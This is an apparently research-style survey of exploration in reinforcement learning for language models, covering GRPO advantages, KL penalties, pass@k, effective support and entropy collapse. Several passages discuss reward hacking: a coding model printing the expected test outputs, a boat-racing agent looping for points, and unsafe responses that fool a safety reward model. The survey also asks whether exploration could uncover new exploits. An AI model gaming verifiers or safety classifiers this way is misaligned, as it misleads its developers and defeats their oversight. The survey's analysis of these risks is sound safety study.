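# Exploration techniques in reinforcement learning for language models: whether they reach behaviours beyond the base model, and what that means for safeguards

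## How reinforcement learning on a language model depends on what the model already samples

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that score a system's actions and make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Exploration is the part of reinforcement learning that concerns which actions the system tries. Only actions the system takes can be scored, so training cannot directly strengthen an action that never occurs. Researchers have proposed techniques to widen what a language model tries during training, hoping it will find new solutions to hard problems. The same techniques might also help a model find more ways around the limits its developers set.

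### From text predictor to policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model already has this form. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, with the episode ending at a stop marker or a length limit. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole response, so the policy is a distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete sampled response, or one complete sequence of actions where the model operates tools. The base model (or prior) is the model before the reinforcement learning in question. It may come straight from pre-training or have already had some fine-tuning.

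A verifier is the program or model that decides whether a rollout earns reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier is an automatic check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which the verifier returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training raises the average of this reward over prompts and responses. The verifier compares the answer with a known one for mathematics and runs a test suite for code. Nobody needs to read the intermediate reasoning, which saves labour but leaves that reasoning unchecked.

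### One training step

The most common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with one another. A step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample a group of G rollouts for each from the current policy.
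2. Run the verifier on every rollout to get rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, i.e. a number that states how much better the rollout did than its group.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage become more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantage less likely.

The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

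$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.38. If four had passed, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards: a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. The rarer the success, the larger its advantage. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation. Its own variant omits that division, so the one success in eight gets an advantage of 0.875.

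Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so training reinforces the detours and mistakes in a successful response along with the steps that mattered. The advantage also doesn't depend on why the verifier accepted the response. Yue and colleagues point out that in mathematics a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and such a rollout gets the same advantage of 2.6 as a sound proof.

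The advantages enter an objective that training maximises. For one prompt q with rollouts o₁ to o_G it is, in the form that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

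Here ρ is the probability of a rollout under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the gradient once this ratio has moved far enough. With ε at 0.2, for example, a response with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% before that batch of rollouts stops raising it further, which is a tight limit for rare responses. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit for this reason.

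The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. Its weight, β, was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. During R1-Zero's 10,400-step run, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point. Other developers leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use a code interpreter, omits it to ease exploration. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty the policy may drift into incoherent output.

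The policy stays close to the base model because of the sampling, which comes earlier in each training step than the KL penalty. The penalty itself is a weak explanation. For a plain objective of reward minus β times the divergence, the best possible policy multiplies the base model's odds of a correct response, against an incorrect one, by e^(1/β). With β at 0.04, that is a factor of about 70 billion. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the exact figure does not carry over, but a penalty of this size still allows very large changes. Yue and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty, setting β at 0.001. The penalty made little difference to accuracy on a single try, but the model trained with it solved far fewer problems in 128 tries than the one trained without it.

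### When every rollout fails

If all eight samples in the earlier group fail, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) The prompt then contributes nothing to the update except through the KL penalty. Eight successes have the same effect, but in that case there was little left to learn. In the simplest form of the exploration problem, training on the model's own rollouts gives no signal on exactly those problems the model cannot solve. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls this "exploration stagnation".

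How often this happens depends on the success rate p of a single rollout. The chance that all G rollouts in a group fail is (1 − p) to the power G, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for hard questions the chance of a usable group is roughly G times p. The table works this out for three group sizes used in practice: eight in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

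| Success rate of one rollout | At least one success in 8 | In 16 | In 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

Larger groups help only in proportion to the extra compute they use. On the hard problem set in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model trained with ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within sixteen tries on only about 35% of problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems with no correct rollout. This is weak evidence that such failures harm performance, since a weaker model will both fail on more problems and score lower.

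*DAPO* discards dead groups, where the rollouts are all right or all wrong, and samples extra prompts until every prompt in the batch gives a learning signal. Yue and colleagues estimate that this takes three to six times as many samples. The discarded prompts also include the ones the model cannot solve. *Max Out GRPO Signal* instead starts the model partway through a reference solution, which makes many dead problems learnable but only works when a solution is already available.

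The model's success rate on a problem can change during a run, because training on problems it sometimes solves changes the weights it also uses on the others. A problem with no successes early on may therefore yield one later. *I-SDPO* (2026) treats the success rate, p, as changing with the training step. In groups of 16 samples, the chance that all are wrong falls from 18.5% at p = 0.1 to 2.8% at p = 0.2. A small increase in p can thus give the model successes to learn from on many more problems, though not on those where p starts near zero and training on other problems does not raise it.

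### Why random search does not fill the gap

Programs that master games such as Go or the Atari titles often start from random play, which sometimes scores. A robot that moves its joints at random will occasionally push something over. Random tokens give a language model no comparable starting point, because nearly all possible sequences are gibberish. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the number of possible sequences as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a response of 1,000 tokens has around 10^5107 possible forms. Each new state is just the old text plus the new token, so all the variation between rollouts has to come from the policy's choice of tokens rather than from outside events.

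The prior from pre-training makes the search feasible by concentrating probability on the tiny part of the space that reads like sensible text, where correct answers turn up often enough to earn reward. Yue and colleagues call this prior a double-edged sword. A sample that departs from it is very likely to be nonsense and score zero, so training pushes the policy back towards responses the base model already favoured.

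Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove this dependence formally in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy gives some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. It is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the base model before a good response appears by chance. Methods such as PPO explore passively, sampling from the current policy with no mechanism to promote novelty. Active exploration, which deliberately seeks informative responses, can greatly reduce how many responses need scoring, but in their framework the number of samples drawn from the model, and so the computation, must still grow with the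 coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the KL weight.

The theorem covers a simplified kind of policy, comparable to a network in which only the last layer trains, and algorithms that access the model only by sampling from it. It does not settle what happens when GRPO updates all the weights of a large model. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step needs the base model to cover good next tokens rather than whole good responses. This much weaker requirement leaves open the possibility that a model combines familiar steps into a new kind of response.

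### Copying and reinforcing

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model to imitate responses supplied by the developer. It raises the probability of each token in those responses, so it works even for responses the model would almost never produce itself. In reinforcement learning, a response affects the training update, on average, in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so a response with almost no probability has almost no effect.

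Reinforcement learning has the advantage that nobody needs to know beforehand how to reach the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitation caps a model at the level of its human examples, and DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero so that human patterns of reasoning would not narrow the search. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with no worked solutions in the training signal. Yang and colleagues cite a purer case, "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that arose because the reward did not prescribe how to play. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour that no one demonstrated, provided the policy happens to sample it first. The accuracy figures cannot show whether R1-Zero's gains include behaviour of that kind or only more frequent use of what the base model could already do.

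Six techniques aim to change what the policy stumbles on:

- An entropy bonus adds a term to the objective that grows with the randomness of the policy's token choices, so that training does not squeeze out the alternatives.
- A temperature schedule varies, in the course of training, the setting that flattens or sharpens token probabilities during sampling.
- Novelty and diversity rewards give extra credit to a rollout that differs from earlier ones or from the others in its group.
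- Self-play has a model generate its own tasks or opponents, so that the difficulty can rise with its skill.
- Tool use places calls to outside programs, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, within the rollout, and their output brings in text the model did not write.
- Alternating distillation with reinforcement learning trains a model on the outputs of another model, or of an earlier version of itself, and then resumes reinforcement learning from the new starting point.

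### Exploits and safeguards

A behaviour that no one demonstrated may also be unwanted. An exploit, or reward hack, earns reward through a flaw in the verifier or the environment without doing the intended task. Yang and colleagues retell the classic case of a boat-racing game in which the trained program kept circling a small area to collect the same items instead of finishing the race. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. If one rollout in eight does this and the other seven fail, its advantage is 2.6, the same as a genuine solution would get in its place. DeepSeek used rule-based checks for R1-Zero because it had seen models exploit learned reward models in large-scale training.

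A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model's behaviour within bounds, such as training to refuse harmful requests, checks on the reward, monitors that inspect outputs, or a sandbox that cuts the model off from other systems. Many exploits breach no safeguard beyond the reward check. For example, a program that just prints the expected outputs spoils a training run but stays inside its sandbox. But an exploit can also defeat another safeguard if that safeguard supplies part of the reward. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. An unsafe response that such a model scores as safe gets past the safeguard and earns reward for doing so.

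If better exploration can reach solutions that the base model does not sample, it may also reach exploits that the base model does not sample. The GRPO update does not distinguish between the two, since both depend on a first success in some group, but their chances of that first success may differ a great deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run passed over its questions about 1.6 times with 16 rollouts each, so the solution to any one question had about 26 chances to appear. A trick that worked against the verifier on every question could have appeared in any of the run's roughly 5.3 million rollouts. At a constant rate of one in a million, it would have appeared about five times.

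## What counts as a behaviour beyond the base model

In one strict sense, reinforcement learning cannot take a language model beyond its base model, because the base model already gives every finite text some probability. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. The responses with non-zero probability form the model's nominal support, which includes every proof, correct or wrong, that fits within the length limit. This holds even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, nevertheless think it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone could produce advanced reasoning in GPT-2.

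### Effective support

A more useful boundary is effective support, i.e. the behaviours a model produces with probability above a stated threshold, so that a stated number of samples is likely to show them. Wu and colleagues apply the threshold to problems. If s(x) is the probability that one response to problem x passes the verifier, the problems within reach at threshold ε are

$$A_\varepsilon = \{x : s(x) > \varepsilon\}$$

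Sharpening makes behaviours already above the threshold more frequent, while expansion lifts behaviours over it, and the same kind of update can do both. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and training multiplies success rates by 20, a problem that starts at 1 in 100 rises to 1 in 5, which is sharpening, while a problem that starts at 1 in 10,000 rises to 1 in 500, which is expansion. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, both would count as sharpening. A claim that a behaviour lies beyond the base model therefore means little without a threshold.

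The sampling settings also matter. Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both tested models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier. They also set top-p to 0.95, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A response that needs even one token from outside that group cannot appear in the test, no matter how many samples are drawn. Yue and colleagues trained their own models at a sampling temperature of 1.0, so training could reach responses that the test settings would almost never produce.

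### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. For a success rate of p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators do not know p, so they draw n samples (at least k), count the c correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples, drawn from the n, that contain no correct response. With 2 correct responses in 256 samples, for example, the estimate of pass@128 is 75%. Putting the observed rate of 2/256 into the simpler formula gives 63%, and that method underestimates pass@k on average. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its problems.

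Rare solutions are hard to detect even with many samples. A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance per sample has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples and about a 56% chance in 8,192. An evaluator who sees no success in 8,192 samples can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. With 256 samples, a common number, that bound is about 1 in 86.

### Three meanings of "new"

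A "new" behaviour can mean a problem the base model did not solve, a strategy it never sampled, or a new combination of skills it already had. A behaviour can be new in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a model might learn a new method for a problem it could already solve, and pass@k would not change.

The number of problems that count as newly solved depends heavily on the sampling budget, as graph colouring shows. In this task, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL-1.5B, a small model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, on puzzles with 20 points. It solved 88% of them on one try, while its base model solved almost none. But the base model solved 41% with 1,024 tries per puzzle and 90% with 4,096, so it could solve most of the puzzles that looked new on one try.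 A puzzle called boxnet gives better evidence that training expanded what the model could solve. After 16,384 tries, the base model had solved 34.5% of the problems and ProRL 49.2%, though both scores were still rising.

A model can also seem to have gained an ability when it has only learned the expected answer format. ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles and generally wrote its answers in the format the verifier expected, while the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and converted answers to that format before checking them.

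Finding a strategy that the base model never sampled requires examining the reasoning itself. Yue and colleagues did this using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens of a text on average. They had a 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version write 16 responses to each of two problems from the 2024 AIME. The base model predicted the trained model's responses about as well as it predicted the more predictable of its own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

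Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can obscure one unlikely but decisive step. In a 1,000-token response, replacing a certain token with one that has a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% but makes the whole response a million times less likely.

Another method is to classify strategies directly. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used a language model to judge how models summed over unknown variables in probability problems. Training a 3-billion-parameter model for 30,000 steps instead of 7,500 made little difference to its strategy. The evidence is direct, but it covers one small model and one narrow type of problem.

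New combinations of known skills are easier to explain. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 27,000 tries. Raising the accuracy of each step to 90% brings the success rate to 12%. Training has then only made the existing steps more reliable, but this is enough to bring the complete solution into effective support. Such gains fit the weaker, step-by-step requirement of Foster and colleagues.

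Wu and colleagues suggest that graph colouring may be such a case, because a solution has to fit many local choices together. Their figures support this only loosely. The base model solves 10% of puzzles with 15 points. If each point were an independent step with the same chance of error, it should solve about 5% of puzzles with 20 points. On a single try, it solves almost none, so something besides independent errors must make the larger puzzles harder.

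### Base models overtake at large k

Pan and colleagues call the dispute over expansion "fundamental and unresolved". It became prominent when Yue and colleagues compared pass@k curves for base models and their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few tries, but as k, the number of tries, rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

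In one GRPO run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5% over 450 steps. Pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3% on the same problems and from 69.1% to 63.9% on held-out problems. Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that the starting model could not.

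Not every comparison came out this way. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six algorithms, and the Reinforce++ version scored 0.5 to 0.6 points above the base model at k = 256 on all three problem sets. Differences this small show neither expansion nor narrowing. The overall result is good evidence that most of the gains were sharpening at thresholds of roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The stronger claim, that all the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, rests on the perplexity test, which is much weaker evidence.

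### Problems gained and lost

A pass@k curve shows only the net change in problems solved, so a model could gain ten problems, lose ten others and appear unchanged. Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples for each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 for most problems in other areas, which were factual questions, science, logic and code. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the reference model did.

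| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

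Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance explains some of the gains and losses, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 can easily be solved in one set of samples and not in another. But chance alone would make gains and losses about equal, and ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 problems while gaining 48. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter models changed least, partly because their reference models already solved most of the problems.

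The simplest theory of this training does not explain the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal update for a reward with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor. Pass@k then cannot fall at any k, and some problems may cross the threshold. Real training departs from this ideal in at least two ways. It uses only a few rollouts per problem, and training on one problem also affects the others.

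The same study compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, using one base model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and one dataset. On one try, the model trained with DAPO solved 40.8% of the Minerva problems, against 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 tries, the DAPO model solved 55.2%, the supervised model 66.9% and the base model 63.2%. Across six benchmarks, supervised training never reduced the number of problems solved, while DAPO reduced it on four. The same base model could therefore have reached more problems than it did with DAPO, although the comparison is unequal because only supervised training supplies worked solutions.

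Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@k can hide a real expansion in the problems a model can solve. If a model solves a problem in 1 of 8 rollouts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1, so further training on it cannot raise that figure. The training can still concentrate the model on a few favoured solutions and so harm its performance on other problems. In their training run, going from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised single-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, averaged over two benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in the run, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

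Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such groups contribute nothing under GRPO. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without comparing it to its group, which lowered the probability of the sampled wrong answers and shifted it towards responses the model had not produced. Training can therefore expand the model's behaviour without a first success. The model may still have been able to solve some of these problems beforehand, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 100 fails eight times in a row 92% of the time. Their full method, which also gives some weight to problems with a few successes, raised pass@256 on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On the other three benchmarks, it changed pass@256 by at most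 0.4 points.

Scoring choices can matter more than any of these effects. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without further training, Chen and colleagues report a pass@256 of 80.9% on Minerva, while Wu and colleagues report 63.2%. Both studies used the same temperature and top-p, but Chen and colleagues accept a response if any of its boxed expressions matches the answer, which they say raises the base model's scores. Other differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. It is therefore much safer to compare results within each study than between them.

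### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky answer, and with hundreds of tries even a poor method may produce the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this is why base models seem to catch up. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if the answer is right and a judge also approves its chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. It uses the pass@k estimator but replaces c, the number of responses with correct answers, with the number that meet both conditions.

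One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using a smaller language model to judge each response several times. The base model caught up on pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the judge to approve the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found solutions the judge approved, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The 2025 AIME is the strongest evidence because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

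Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one. The proof assumes a large group with both successes and failures, so it does not cover problems on which every rollout fails. Because the result holds only on average, individual responses with unsound reasoning can still be rewarded. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of those responses.

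Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to see whether correct answers came from luck. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 and the trained model to 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, with one ambiguous case left out. These checks suggest that luck does not explain most of the base model's successes, but the AIME sample is tiny. Hand-checking can also miss errors. One AIME solution that they print as a correct example adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then makes a second error of 100 that cancels the first.

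The automated judge has larger problems. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, but kept the final answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges showed no drop either, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning had little effect on acceptance rates. A judge that overlooks a single wrong number might still reject a worse argument, since later steps ignore that number, but overlooking the loss of a quarter of the reasoning is harder to excuse.

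Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. The AIME results may still reflect sounder reasoning in the trained model, but this judge cannot establish that.

Two further studies give reasons to doubt that training on final answers reliably improves the reasoning behind them, even when the answers get better. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether cutting the reasoning short changed a model's answer, and whether an outside verifier could recover the answer from the reasoning. RLVR generally improved neither measure, except on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of outputs without reshaping the model's internal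 representations of arithmetic errors. Neither result rules out that training lets models solve new problems.

### Exploits in the counts

These measures reveal little about exploits. Pass@k counts any response that the verifier accepts as a success, so it can't distinguish a problem gained through an exploit from one gained through a real solution. Likewise, the base model may have "solved" a lost problem only because the verifier made a mistake. Wu and colleagues warn that rare false acceptances can affect their counts when many responses are sampled per problem. If a verifier wrongly accepts one response in 5,000, a problem has an 81% chance of appearing solved after 8,192 samples. CoT-Pass@K could in principle filter out such cases, but only if its judge detects bad reasoning.

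Yue and colleagues point out that a random guess will almost never pass a full set of code tests, which makes code seem like safer evidence. But deliberate shortcuts, such as printing the expected outputs, work every time if the model can see or infer the tests. The benchmarks in these studies also give a model less to exploit than a training environment in which it can edit files or run commands, so a low count of new solutions on a mathematics benchmark is weak evidence about new exploits elsewhere.

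Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than the methods used to solve them, and one exploit may work on thousands of problems. If the model could already solve those problems honestly, switching to the exploit would leave pass@k unchanged. To find out whether an exploit is new, evaluators would need a way to recognise it and many samples from the base model. Even if they found no exploit in 8,192 samples, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700. At that rate, an exploit that worked on every prompt would appear about 1,900 times in a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

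## Entropy bonuses and temperature schedules

The simplest way to make a policy explore more is to make its token choices more random. Developers can add an entropy bonus to the training objective or raise the sampling temperature. Both methods act on one token at a time, whereas a new way of solving a problem may take hundreds of tokens.

### Token-level entropy and the bonus

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For the next token v after the text s, it is

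$$H(s) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v\mid s)\,\ln \pi(v\mid s)$$

The entropy H of a model's next-token distribution is zero if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.33. Raising e to that power gives 1.4, so the choice is about as open as one between 1.4 equally likely tokens. The token-level entropy of a policy is the average of H over all positions in its rollouts.

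An entropy bonus adds this average to the training objective J, multiplied by a coefficient α:

$$J_{\text{bonus}} = J + \alpha H$$

An entropy bonus makes training give up a little reward in return for more varied tokens. It has long been common in reinforcement learning for games and robots, but it works poorly for language models. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried four coefficients in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus barely affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but accuracy was no better than with other methods.

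The size of the vocabulary is a likely reason. In the three-token example, moving 1% of the probability from the most likely token to 100,000 junk tokens raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50. The bonus rewards this increase just as it would reward one from a real alternative, but a 100-token passage would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one junk token.

### Why entropy collapses

Without countermeasures, entropy usually falls steeply during training, a pattern called entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

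Entropy falls because a pre-trained model tends to be right when it is confident, so successful rollouts consist largely of tokens it already favoured. In the three-token example, if an update adds 1 to the most likely token's score before softmax, that token's probability rises from 90% to 96% and the entropy halves to 0.17. If the rarest token gets the same increase instead, the entropy rises only slightly, to 0.34. Since rewards mostly reinforce favoured tokens, the next batch contains more of them, and the alternatives get fewer chances to earn reward.

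Cui and colleagues put this into a formula. For a simplified policy in which every token's score can move separately, a training step of size η changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

where a is the sampled token and A its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls. The second π(a|s) appears because training meets likely tokens more often. At equal advantage, the likeliest token in the example gets 900 times the push of the rarest. When Cui and colleagues measured the covariance in a GRPO run, it stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, so the problems a model already solves do the most to narrow it.

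Under GRPO, successes and failures do not cancel out in their effect on entropy, even though advantages average zero within a group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*. They prove that, for a sufficiently probable response, a positive advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. In their measurements, the model was consistently more confident in its successful rollouts than in its failed ones, so the successes had the larger effect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues find the same imbalance at the token level in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*.

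But training on failures does not always raise entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that lowering the probability of an already unlikely token sharpens the distribution. It also describes the loss of entropy as natural, since a policy that learns the right answer should become more certain of it. The loss harms exploration when it removes alternatives that the model still needs on other problems.

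### A fitted law and its ceiling

Cui and colleagues found that one curve described the relation between entropy H and validation accuracy R in all their runs without entropy control:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data but not, in the paper's tests, on which of three training algorithms was used. As H falls towards zero, e^H falls towards 1, so accuracy can rise no higher than b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero.

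The law predicts well within such runs. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 steps to forecast the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. But entropy and accuracy both change fast at first and then level off, so a smooth curve with two constants could fit them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because runs with other starting models or with outside data show different patterns.

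The ceiling concerns accuracy on a single try. A policy that reached it would have zero entropy and give the same response to a problem every time, so extra samples would add nothing and pass@k would equal pass@1 for every k. Given many tries, the base model, with its higher entropy, may still solve a larger share of problems than the ceiling, as the crossing pass@k curves of Yue and colleagues suggest.

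### Changing which tokens an update moves

*DAPO* clips each token separately, and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.2. The old upper limit allowed a token's probability to grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per update, so it never restrained tokens already above about 83%. It restrained only less likely tokens, including the rare successful ones that would raise entropy. If every update pushed a token to the limit, climbing from 1% to 10% would take 13 updates under the old limit and 10 under the new one. The change therefore lets a rare token's probability grow faster after a success, but doesn't help produce that success.

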